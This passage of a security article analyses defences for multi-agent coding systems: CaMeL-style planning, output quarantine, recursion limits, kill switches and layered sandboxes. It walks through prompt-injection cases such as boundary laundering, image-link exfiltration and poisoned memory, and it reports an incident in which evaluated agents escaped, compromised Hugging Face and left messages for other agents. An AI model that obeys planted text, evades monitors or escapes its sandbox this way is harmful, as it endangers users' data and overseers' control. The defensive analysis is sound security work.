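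An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The email came from outside, so it is labeled untrusted, and the address taken from it inherits that label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions. One policy might let the program fetch email freely and send it to trusted addresses, but require the user's approval before sending it to any other address.

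*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) formally models a similar case. Text planted in the email can't change the reminder's subject or body, because the planner wrote both before the program read the email. The recipient's address stays marked as untrusted, so a policy can block the reminder.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. Strict policies also send more questions to the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

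### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still works when agents delegate to one another. They gave CaMeL to three agents: an orchestrator, one that could query a database of job applicants, and one that could send email and Slack messages. For simplicity, they set no policies on the data. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

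The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the database text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner trusted the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Claude Code workers face a similar risk, because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message.

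They also prove that the same problem can arise in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which one agent reads untrusted data. If that agent has a worker, some request will make it write what it read into the worker's instructions. If it is a worker itself, some request will make its orchestrator copy its result into the next instruction. The proof assumes that agents can carry out such requests. It shows that some requests are unsafe, but many others may never mix data with instructions.

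Multi-CaMeL gives each delegation two channels, one for the instruction and one for the data. The instruction might be to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, while the content and recipient travel separately as values that the worker's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their labels as they move between agents, so a policy can still apply several steps later.

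Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% probably understates the risk from boundary laundering, because the benchmark reuses attack goals from a test of single agents.

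Untrusted data can still decide which of the planner's prewritten branches the program follows. The interpreter can also miss an indirect influence. For example, a program might set a bug's priority to "normal" and change it only if the bug report mentions a crash. If the report mentions no crash, the priority stays "normal" and keeps its trusted label, even though the untrusted report determined the outcome.

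### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), early tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, found almost no successful attacks and comparable task performance. Results on harder tasks are less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues also used AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table shows the share of 112 tasks completed when no attack was under way.

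| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Running CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less. These results support that only weakly, since running CaMeL in each agent lowered Claude Fable 5's score more than GPT-4.1's. Their tests on the extended version of AgentDojo are better evidence, because multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-4.1's score from 78.4% to 24.7%, but GPT-5.5's only from 86.6% to 66.0%.

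Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't add a step when a result shows that the job needs one, as an ordinary agent can. In some runs, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The orchestrator's program didn't detect the mismatch and used the wrong data.

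CaMeL also needs more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over 17 tasks, the models' output rose from about 13,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to 456,000. Retries may explain part of the increase, because the protected agents had up to five tries at a task. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than simple filters because it writes programs instead of short tool requests.

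Cheaper alternatives to CaMeL exist, but it is hard to tell which design is better. *CapLite* (2026) describes one that stopped every attack in tests on small models and completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. On new attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent reads it. But CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks, while PromptArmor completed 90%.

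For an assistant that can only do harmless things, that result favours the filter. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security could be as small as two attacks. But a filter offers no guarantee against new attacks, which matters much more when the agent can make payments or publish software.

### Letting only typed fields through

A bug-fixing agent that can't read the bug report has to guess what is wrong. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined agent return information only as numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a set the developer wrote in advance. An instruction such as "publish the credential" doesn't fit in any of these fields. The researchers also cap the length of returned lists, because an attacker could encode a message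 in a long series of numbers.

Their bug fixer works in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the repository. It returns a bug category, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places in the code, with file and line numbers.
2. A planner that has not seen the report uses these fields and a clean copy of the repository to write three possible plans.
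3. A judge model that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. Another agent carries out that plan in a clean copy of the repository.

Jacob and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs. They planted an instruction to create an unrelated file. An ordinary agent followed it in 98.9% of runs, and the protected agent never did. Without an attack, the ordinary agent fixed 68.3% of the bugs and the protected agent fixed 45.0%.

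The same method had no measurable downside in Jacob and colleagues' shopping and calendar tests, probably because a product rating or a meeting time fits easily into a field. A bug report often includes an explanation that a category and a line number can't capture. Choosing fields that keep enough of that explanation takes work, and they needed considerable testing to settle on theirs.

### Holding patches for tests and review

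A patch can't pass through typed fields, because it has to contain new code. It can wait outside the main project until someone has checked it, as code from human contributors often does. For worker 3, a team could arrange this as follows:

1. When the worker finishes, software outside its sandbox extracts a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, and discards the rest of the folder. Altered git hooks and stray files don't come along.
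2. The software compares the changed files with the task. It asks a person before continuing if the patch touches build scripts, existing tests or instruction files for agents.
3. It applies the patch to a fresh clone in a separate sandbox with no credentials or network access, and runs the project's original tests as well as any new ones.
4. A reviewer reads the diff, and the orchestrator merges it only after approval.

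The original tests matter because a worker that writes both the patch and its tests can make them agree. If the reviewer is another model, it needs to be quarantined too, because a comment in the code can contain instructions. It should have no tools and return only "approve" or "reject". A hostile comment might still get the patch approved, so a person should review anything that will reach customers.

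The orchestrator should also leave the worker's commit messages unread. They are free text from the worker, just like its summary.

### One bug report through three quarantines

Suppose a bug report correctly describes the program crashing on dates before 1970. In a comment on the report, a stranger gives an instruction to publish the deployment credential and falsely claims that the login code causes the crash. The user wants the bug fixed and the report forwarded in full to the developers of a library.

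| | Dual-LLM pattern | Typed fields | Patch held for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to publish the credential | Reaches only the model without tools | Doesn't fit any field | Reaches the worker, so sandbox and credential limits must stop it |
| False claim about the login code | Stays in the stored text | Can survive as a valid file number | Can lead to a needless change, which the diff shows |
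| Subtle flaw in the patch | No patch, because the planner can't read about the bug | Possible if the false location misleads the fixing agent | Survives if tests and reviewer both miss it |
| Full text of the report | Passes through unread | Can't pass | Outside the scope of this check |

The false claim is hard to stop because software can check that file 41 exists but not that it contains the bug. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such deception. The agent that receives the number might find nothing wrong in the login code and give up, which wastes a run. Or it might weaken the login check while trying to fix it, so a patch needs review even if the agent that wrote it never saw the hostile comment.

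The dual-LLM pattern can forward the report without exposing the privileged model to its text, but the hostile comment reaches the recipient intact. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit. A fixed plan can ensure that an email goes to John, but it can't prevent planted text in a calendar from altering the email's contents. Any agent that reads the forwarded report needs its own quarantine.

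### Software that opens the results

A quarantine can also fail even when no other agent reads the worker's output. If a worker alters Git hooks or filters, they can run later outside its sandbox. Similarly, if a worker changes a project settings file that names a command, the developer's editor may run that command with the developer's access.

Security researchers found similar weaknesses in real products in 2026. In his SC Media column, Karliner describes seven case studies by his company's research team in which agents in popular coding tools escaped their sandboxes through interactions with trusted software outside. He concludes that the security boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output.

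For the eight workers, that includes code editors, build tools, test runners and the server that builds releases. The release server matters most because it needs the deployment credential. If it automatically builds every branch with that credential available, worker 3's code can run with access to the credential once its branch is pushed. The server should build unreviewed branches without any credentials and use the deployment credential only for code that reviewers have approved.

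Even displaying text can send data out. Willison warned in 2023 that an assistant's answer might include an image whose web address contains private data. When a program displays the answer, it requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. This can happen under the dual-LLM pattern too, because the controller displays the quarantined model's text. Willison recommends that assistants show links and images only from approved addresses.

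### Memory that outlasts the worker

Many agents save notes for later sessions. If worker 3 saves the false claim about the login code on Monday, a new worker may load it on Tuesday, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger's comment. Stopping worker 3 leaves the note in its file. Anthropic warns that injected text can persist in product memory, project instruction files, shared workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent reloads the text each time it starts.

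Memory can also pass text to an agent with more authority. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one agent reviews proposed code changes and another deploys them. A hostile comment misleads the reviewing agent, whose summary goes into a memory store. The deploying agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as trusted background, and releases malicious code. Each step resembles something ordinary agent systems do.

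*AgentSys* (2026) addresses a shorter-lived version of the problem, in which hostile text stays in an agent's working memory and affects later steps in the same task. A temporary worker reads each tool result and returns only a small structured object, which software checks against a format the main agent declared beforehand. The main agent never receives the raw text. A team could apply the same check before a worker saves a note for later sessions, but a false value in a valid field could still pass and remain in the notes.

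Labels help with that if they stay attached to each note. Worker 5 can use a note marked "from a public comment, unconfirmed" to decide where to look, but a policy stops the note from being used to justify a release. Without labels, the simplest protection is to give workers that read untrusted text no write access to lasting memory. They can propose notes as a diff, which a person can review along with the patch. Anthropic expects classifiers that scan memory at the start of a session to become more common, but these can miss attacks, as any detector can. A team should therefore keep old versions of its memory files so it can restore one from before worker 3 read the comment.

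## What do recursion bans, budgets and kill switches stop?

Output quarantine limits what worker 3 can send to the orchestrator, but worker 3 might also start more agents. If a hostile comment persuades it that the bug needs a huge investigation, it could start eight, and each of those could start another eight. A recursion ban stops workers from starting agents. Budgets limit how much the existing workers can do, and a kill switch shuts them down.

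### How the harness enforces a recursion ban

If every agent starts eight others, the numbers grow quickly.

| Layers of workers | Agents in the last layer | All agents, with the orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 64 | 73 |
| 3 | 512 | 585 |

For d layers, the total is (8^(d+1) − 1) / 7.

The simplest way to ban recursion is to leave the tool that starts agents off the worker's tool list. A product that permits some nesting also has to track depth. The orchestrator is at depth zero, its workers are at depth one, and the harness withholds the tool from any worker at the limit. Claude Code works this way, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The exception is a fork, a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. At the limit, a fork still has the tool on its list but gets an error if it calls it.

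OpenClaw applies the current limit to workers that are already running, so when an administrator lowers the limit, those workers lose the tool too.

Users can still misconfigure the ban. Claude Code lets them list which types of worker an orchestrator may start. If they put the same list in a worker's own definition, Claude Code ignores the listed types and lets that worker start any type, unless it is already at the depth limit.

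### Default limits in five products

The defaults below come from the companies' documentation, including OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Those for Codex are from June 2026.

| Product | Layers of workers | Workers at once | Can users allow more layers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session | Yes |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each agent | No |
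| Hermes | 1 | 10 in a batch | Yes, without a maximum |

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has the strictest rule. Its workers can't call other workers even if the user grants them every tool, according to a summary by OpenLink Software (2026).

Claude Code's limits changed several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) allowed chains of up to five levels. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that the July version turned nesting off by default and added the limit of 20 workers at once. In August, Anthropic removed a cap of 200 workers per session because long sessions were reaching it. By November, the default was three layers. A team that depends on a particular limit should therefore set it explicitly.

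A limit on simultaneous workers doesn't limit the total. Claude Code can now start any number of workers over a long session, provided no more than 20 run at once. If it starts eight workers, each of those starts eight more, and each of those starts another eight, the total is 584. The old cap on the total would have stopped Claude Code about a third of the way through.

OpenClaw's limit on children applies to each agent separately, so it does little to cap the total number of agents in a deep tree. Five children per agent over five layers comes to 3,905 workers, and the documented limits would let them all run at once. The machine's capacity or the model provider's limits would probably stop the growth long before that, but neither is a safety control the user chose.

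### What a ban prevents

Each worker makes its own requests to the model, so a deep tree of agents can run up a large bill. OpenAI warns that raising Codex's depth limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, with each new agent delegating again. Nous Research gives the same reason for keeping Hermes flat by default.

Nesting also makes it harder to trace where an instruction came from. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from its direct children. If a worker in the third layer reads a hostile comment, two other agents rewrite its report before it reaches the orchestrator. Claude Code keeps each worker's transcript for 30 days by default, so an investigator can usually reconstruct the chain, but probably not during the attack.

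Workers also pass their permissions down to any agents they start, and OpenClaw has no setting that cuts an agent off from the shared credentials. A recursion ban keeps worker 3's access from spreading to the eight agents it might start and the 64 that those eight might start, but it doesn't reduce worker 3's own access.

The recursion ban prevents some useful delegation. Anthropic suggests nesting for a reviewer that starts a separate worker to verify each finding. A worker that can't delegate also has to read every untrusted page itself instead of giving it to a helper with no tools. I think one layer of workers is enough for the eight bug fixes, because the orchestrator can start those helpers itself.

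### Shells, scheduled jobs and messages

A worker with a shell can start any program on the machine, including another copy of the coding agent. Claude Code's depth limit applies to the tool for starting workers, so it doesn't cover a copy started from the shell. The sandbox may still keep that copy from working, because an agent has to contact its model and the eight workers' egress allowlist contains only a package registry.

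A scheduled job can start an agent hours after the worker has finished. Claude Code withholds its scheduling tools from ordinary background workers, but members of an agent team (a group of sessions that Claude starts and supervises) keep them. Hermes runs scheduled jobs unattended, and Nous Research documents a tool that lets the agent manage them. A worker with a shell may also be able to use the operating system's scheduler, which could run the job outside the sandbox.

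A worker can also restart a finished agent instead of starting a new one. Claude Code's background workers keep a tool for sending messages, and a message to a finished worker restarts it with its full history. Worker 3 could therefore restart worker 5 if it knew worker 5's name or ID. Claude Code doesn't check the limit of 20 when this happens.

Anthropic prevents such a message from approving a pending permission request or changing another worker's settings, so worker 5 would act only within its own permissions. Those may still be broader than worker 3's. Nous Research takes the simpler approach of removing the message-sending tool from Hermes workers.

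### What each budget limits

| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers at once | 20 in Claude Code | How fast the swarm can act | The total over a long session |
| Turns | 30 per worker in Gemini CLI | Rounds of the agent loop | A long command that one turn starts |
| Time | 10 minutes per worker in Gemini CLI, 30 in Codex batch jobs | How long a worker runs | Damage in the first minute |
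| Tokens | 100,000 for all workers in a Codex example | Use of the model, and most of the cost | Destructive commands, which are short |
| Processes and memory | A cap on a container | Load on the machine | Anything one small program can do |

Some limits only pause a worker. When a Claude Code worker reaches its maximum number of turns, the harness returns its partial output and the orchestrator can resume it. An orchestrator misled by a hostile summary could keep resuming it.

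A limit is much stronger if the whole tree of agents shares it. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a token budget that covers all the workers in a Codex session and ends the turn when they have used it up. A shared budget of 100,000 tokens limits the total to 100,000 however many workers there are, whereas 584 workers with that budget each could use 58.4 million. However, one worker could use up the shared budget and leave nothing for the others.

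Budgets work well against loops that run too long, but poorly against a single bad action such as deleting a remote branch, which takes one command and very few tokens.

### Asking an agent to stop

A stop message works only if the agent receives it and acts on it, and a worker misled by hostile text may keep working. Some stop features depend on a model's cooperation in this way. In Codex, for example, a user can ask the orchestrator to stop a worker.

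Asking a worker to stop may also leave its programs running. Since November 2026, Claude Code has delivered messages to a busy background worker sooner by moving the worker's current command to the background. Anthropic says this doesn't stop the command. If worker 3 is running a script that deletes files, the worker could receive a "stop" message while the script continues.

A hard kill ends the agent from outside, without its cooperation. The stop key in Claude Code's task list comes closer to this, because the harness ends the worker's run. But the worker's history remains, and if Claude stopped the worker, a later message from Claude can restart it. If the user stopped it, Claude Code refuses such messages at first.

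Claude Code's workers share the orchestrator's process, so the operating system can't kill one worker alone. If each worker runs in its own virtual machine, an operator can shut one down and leave the others running.

A stop command for a swarm has to reach every descendant. In OpenClaw, cancelling an orchestrator also cancels the workers below it. If a user resets a conversation and OpenClaw can't cancel all its workers, it reports a failure and keeps the conversation so the user can try again. This is much safer than reporting success while a worker is still running.

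### What a hard kill has to reach

Ending the agent's own process is only part of the job. A complete kill covers five things:

- **The process tree or virtual machine.** On Linux, the programs that a process has started can keep running after it ends. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine ends them all.
- **Tokens.** A stolen token works from any computer, so the service that issued it has to revoke it.
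- **Queued and scheduled work.** A build server may still hold a job that worker 3 submitted, and a scheduler may start a new agent tomorrow.
- **Accounts the agent created.** During the events that led up to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, an agent used a stolen administrator token to create a lasting user account on an internal package service, as OpenAI recounts in its technical report. Revoking the token would not have removed the account.
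- **Notes left for later agents.** Agents at OpenAI also left messages in the same service, and other agents found and used them. Memory files and shared folders can carry messages in the same way.

The order of the shutdown steps also matters. An operator should stop the orchestrator and any scheduler early, or they may replace the workers as fast as the operator ends them. Cutting off the network first halts outside damage from all eight workers at once and leaves their files and memory intact as evidence. When OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that the package service had been compromised, they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

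Recursion bans, budgets and kill switches don't bring back stolen data or remove a malicious release from customers' computers. If worker 3 could have read the deployment credential, the team has to replace it, because a copy may exist somewhere they can't search. A kill can also do damage, for instance by interrupting a database change halfway through. Backups help repair that damage and restore deleted branches, but only if the workers' credentials couldn't delete the backups too.

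### How delay multiplies the damage

The number of actions a swarm takes before it stops is roughly

action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to end).

If each of the eight workers makes two tool calls a minute and stopping them takes 30 minutes, they make 8 × 2 × 30 = 480 calls before they stop. If only worker 3 is following hostile instructions, it makes 60 of those calls.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of damage. Most of the 480 may be harmless file reads, while a single call might publish the credential or run a script that deletes 10,000 files. But each extra minute lets the swarm make another 16 calls, any of which could be harmful.

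The formula also shows which delays are most worth shortening. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 20 to notice the problem, eight to decide what to do and two to end the workers. Halving the time to end the workers saves 16 calls, while halving the time to notice the problem saves 160, so better monitoring would help more here than a faster kill switch.

Detection was also the slow step at OpenAI. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment the next day. Responders had already linked an alert to an earlier evaluation run on 27 June, but advised that the run did not need to stop. At the eight workers' pace, agents could make about 253,000 calls in the 11 days from 8 to 19 July.

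### How isolation hid Claude Cowork from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer and alerts the security team to suspicious behaviour. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's actions. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps the security software out. The software can detect the program that runs the virtual machine, but not the processes or files inside it.

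Stronger isolation can therefore increase the time it takes to notice a problem. If worker 3 ran directly on a developer's computer and tried to read a folder of keys, the security software might flag the attempt within seconds. If it ran in a virtual machine, it couldn't reach the keys, but the same software wouldn't detect it searching the project for other secrets.

Anthropic's remedy lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a team collected the logs hourly, people could read about an event 30 minutes after it happened, on average. In the example, that delay allows another 480 calls.

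Lost visibility is a poor reason to give up the virtual machine, which prevents much of the damage that the security software could only report. A team can recover some of that visibility by continuously sending logs out of the machine and monitoring its network proxy. The proxy's records are more trustworthy if it runs outside the virtual machine, because an attacker who controls the machine can tamper with logs produced inside it. But the proxy records only network traffic, so it would miss a worker that damages files in the workspace.

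### Stopping agents automatically

Letting software decide when to stop workers can remove most of the delay of a human decision, but it will also stop some workers unnecessarily. Auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. If a team ended the whole swarm at every block, 480 harmless calls would produce about two false alarms, or one every 15 minutes, so few teams would leave such a switch on for long.

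A graduated response wastes less work. The system might pause worker 3 after one blocked action, cut off its network access after several in a row, and end all eight workers immediately after any attempt to use the deployment credential. The last rule can be drastic because no bug fix requires that credential, so a worker doing its assigned task should almost never trigger it.

After the July incident, OpenAI announced better monitoring and alerts, checks on its models' written reasoning, and more centralised incident response. These measures should shorten the time it takes to notice an incident and decide what to do. OpenAI also believes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but they were not active in the evaluation.

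Claude Code gained some smaller automatic stops in November 2026. A session that repeats a task at its own pace now ends if Claude doesn't schedule the next round. Previously, Claude Code scheduled a fallback. When Anthropic's safeguards stop a worker, Claude Code now tells the orchestrator to retry with a narrower request or inform the user rather than do the work itself. Without that change, stopping a worker could move a dangerous task to an agent with more access.

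These changes stop a loop or a worker, but a team still has to make sure the credentials stop working too. One way is to issue tokens that last ten minutes and have a monitoring program outside the sandbox renew them only while everything looks normal. If the monitor crashes or loses contact, the workers lose access within ten minutes, even if nobody has noticed.

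## How much protection do the layers give together?

The seven layers around Worker 3 can amount to only one real obstacle to a particular harm, because most layers do little against most harms, and layers that work against the same harm can fail together.

### Seven harms against seven layers

The table below assumes a careful set-up. Each worker has its own sandbox, which covers its file tools as well as its shell commands. The worker can write only to its worktree and the shared .git directory, can contact only the package registry, and has no access to the deployment credential.

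"Blocks" means the layer stops the harm as long as it works as configured. "Narrows" means the layer reduces the number of ways to cause the harm, or limits the damage. "Detects" means a check catches some cases and misses others. Each rating describes the layer's effect on the harm itself, whatever caused it, because obeying injected text is rated in its own row.

| Harm | Worktree | Sandbox | Tool and credential limits | Detectors and classifiers | Output quarantine | Recursion ban and budgets | Kill switch |
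| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwriting another worker's files | Narrows | Blocks | Narrows | Detects | No effect | No effect | Narrows |
| Reading secrets | No effect | Narrows | Blocks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows |
| Sending data through an allowed service | No effect | Narrows | Narrows | Detects | No effect | No effect | Narrows |
| Obeying injected text | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect | No effect | Narrows |
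| Passing on poisoned results | No effect | Narrows | Narrows | Detects | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Starting more agents | No effect | Narrows | Narrows | Detects | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Continuing after it should stop | No effect | Narrows | Narrows | Detects | No effect | Narrows | Blocks |

Only three of the 49 cells block a harm outright. Worktrees narrow but don't block the harm they're meant to prevent, because a shell command in one worktree can write to another. The sandbox blocks that write, but it can't protect another worker's branch, which is in the shared .git directory.

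The classifier doesn't stop a worker from reading secrets in project files, because auto mode allows those reads without a check. It can intervene only once the worker tries to send a secret somewhere.

If an agent tries to leak data through an allowed service, only the sandbox's file rules help, by limiting the data the agent can access and send. The egress allowlist doesn't block the leak because it permits the destination, as it did in the Cowork leak.

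Only the detector can help prevent a worker from obeying injected text. The other layers limit what the worker can do afterwards, so a team should set them up assuming that a worker has already obeyed.

Output quarantine helps limit the spread of agents because worker 3's summary could lead the orchestrator to start more workers, which the recursion ban allows. The ban only narrows this harm, since some workers can start an agent from a shell. The kill switch shortens every harm in the table but doesn't undo any of them.

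### When failure rates multiply

If three layers all protect against the same harm, an attacker has to get past all three. Suppose each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, meaning one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several layers at once. Suppose such a fault defeats all three layers 5% of the time, and they fail independently otherwise. The chance that all three fail is then

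0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. That is 51 times the figure without the shared fault, and it changes which improvements are worth making.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| The same layers with a 5% shared fault | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared fault also defeats | 5.0% |
| Halve each of the three layers' own failure rates | 5.0% |
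| Halve the shared fault | 2.6% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared fault cannot affect | 0.5% |

Testing each layer separately would not show how often they fail together. Three layers that each fail in 10% of tests would all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but about 5% of the time if half of each layer's failures came from one fault that disables all three.

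Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose half of all attackers get past each layer 19% of the time and the other half 1%. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail against about 0.34% of attackers, more than three times the 0.1% estimate from multiplying the averages.

### Faults that layers share

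A single credential can defeat several controls if many systems accept it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, July 2026) attributes part of the damage in the Hugging Face breach to a fixed database password and a reusable key for a private network.

A single settings file can weaken several layers of protection in Claude Code. If a developer permanently approves a download command for worker 2, the rule normally covers the other workers' worktrees too, according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*. A rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's sandbox documentation. One approval can therefore remove the prompt, the file limits and the network limits on that command for all eight workers. An administrator can prevent this by turning off these retries, or a user can add a rule that requires a prompt before each one.

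A proxy often does several jobs. Claude Code's proxy enforces the list of approved domains, and it can also keep real credentials away from the worker. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. A flaw in the proxy could therefore defeat both the network limit and the credential limit. Custom proxies are especially suspect, because Anthropic found that its own custom proxy was the part that failed in Cowork.

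Some controls run in the same process as the agent they restrict. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced file access restrictions at the same privilege level they used to process input. An attacker who takes over the part that reads untrusted text may then be able to change the file access check too.

Using the same model as worker and detector is risky, but different models can also fail together if they share an assumption. Any classifier that judges actions by the user's wishes would probably have accepted the request in Anthropic's phishing exercise, whichever model it used. A file rule applies regardless of what the user wants, so it makes a better second layer.

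### Red Hat's test of two sandboxes

Several sandbox mechanisms can rely on the same kernel. In July 2026, Red Hat published a test of two sandboxes that protect against different attacks. A Kata microVM gives the agent its own kernel, while NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts files, system calls and network destinations but shares a kernel with the agent.

Red Hat ran the same coding agent and model in three pods. One pod used only a microVM, another used only OpenShell, and the third ran OpenShell inside a microVM. Each pod faced two attacks. The first tried to send the pod's environment variables, which can include API keys, to a simulated attacker's server. The second exploited a Linux kernel flaw, present since 2017, that let a program in one container change the in-memory copy of a file that other containers also used.

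Red Hat checked whether the second attack had escaped by starting a new container from the same image on the same machine and looking for the change there. It cleared the machine's file cache between tests so that one could not affect the next.

| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending environment variables out | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering a file that other containers use | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

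The microVM let the data out because it doesn't filter network traffic. OpenShell didn't stop the kernel attack even with all its protections on, because all three depend on the kernel working correctly, so one kernel bug can make them all fail.

Red Hat sells the microVM product and an AI platform developed jointly with NVIDIA, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that customers need both sandboxes. The results are still believable, because they follow from how the two sandboxes work and Red Hat has published the code for repeating the test. But the test covered only two attacks, each suited to one of the sandboxes, so it can't show how often the combination would stop attacks in general.

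Red Hat also ran the data theft directly in each pod, without the model. It argues that this is a stronger test of OpenShell, because the sandbox gets no help from a model that might refuse. That is right for testing the boundary, but OpenShell's allowlist permitted only the model's address, not the attacking server. Stealing data through an allowed service would have been a harder test.

The combined pod covered more attacks than either sandbox alone, but it had no backup against the data theft, which only OpenShell stopped, or the kernel attack, which only the microVM stopped. The pair's failure rate for an attack is therefore not the product of two small failure rates. If OpenShell missed 10% of attempted thefts, the pair would also miss 10%, because the microVM lets that traffic through.

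In the combined design, OpenShell and the agent also share a kernel inside the microVM. A different kernel flaw might disable OpenShell's network filter. The microVM would then limit the damage to the machine but would not stop the data from leaving. A second network filter outside the microVM would provide a backup.

### How one layer can weaken another

A sandbox often replaces human approval instead of adding to it. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, including commands that change files, even if the user has chosen to approve every file edit. Skipping approval adds little risk from attacks that the sandbox is good at stopping. Suppose the sandbox misses 1% of them, and a tired reviewer catches 5% of those, roughly the refusal rate late in a session in Anthropic's study. Removing the reviewer raises the overall miss rate only from 0.95% to 1%.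 It adds more risk for actions the sandbox permits, such as deleting a worker's own unfinished fix.

Some settings remove more protection than their names suggest. In Claude Code's mode for skipping permission prompts, sandboxed commands can contact hosts outside the allowlist unless the user or an administrator has turned on a stricter network setting. Commands retried outside the sandbox also run without a prompt. A developer who skips prompts because the sandbox is on may therefore lose much of the sandbox's protection. If a user turns off the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits, automatic approval stays on by default. Anthropic warns that a command could then write files that give later commands wider access.

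Worktrees also weaken the sandbox, though less, because workers can't commit unless part of the shared .git directory is writable. Docker's sandbox avoids this with a clone mode, in which the agent works in a separate clone inside the sandbox and can only read the original repository. The agent's changes stay in the sandbox until the user fetches them or the agent pushes them to a remote repository.

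An outside process that can grant exceptions is a more serious weakness. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can cause this process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so an attacker could not use a persuasive prompt to get one.

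That design was hard to keep. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine so that the loop would survive a failed start-up. It later moved out local MCP servers too, partly because some of them had to communicate with programs on the user's computer. Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakened security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. But each part outside the virtual machine needs its own controls.

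An exception can also allow more than the user intended. If a user lets a tool run outside Claude Code's sandbox and the tool acts on a file in the project, a worker can edit that file to change what the tool does. The permission to edit the file and the exception for the tool might each look reasonable alone.

### Scoring the strength of a sandbox

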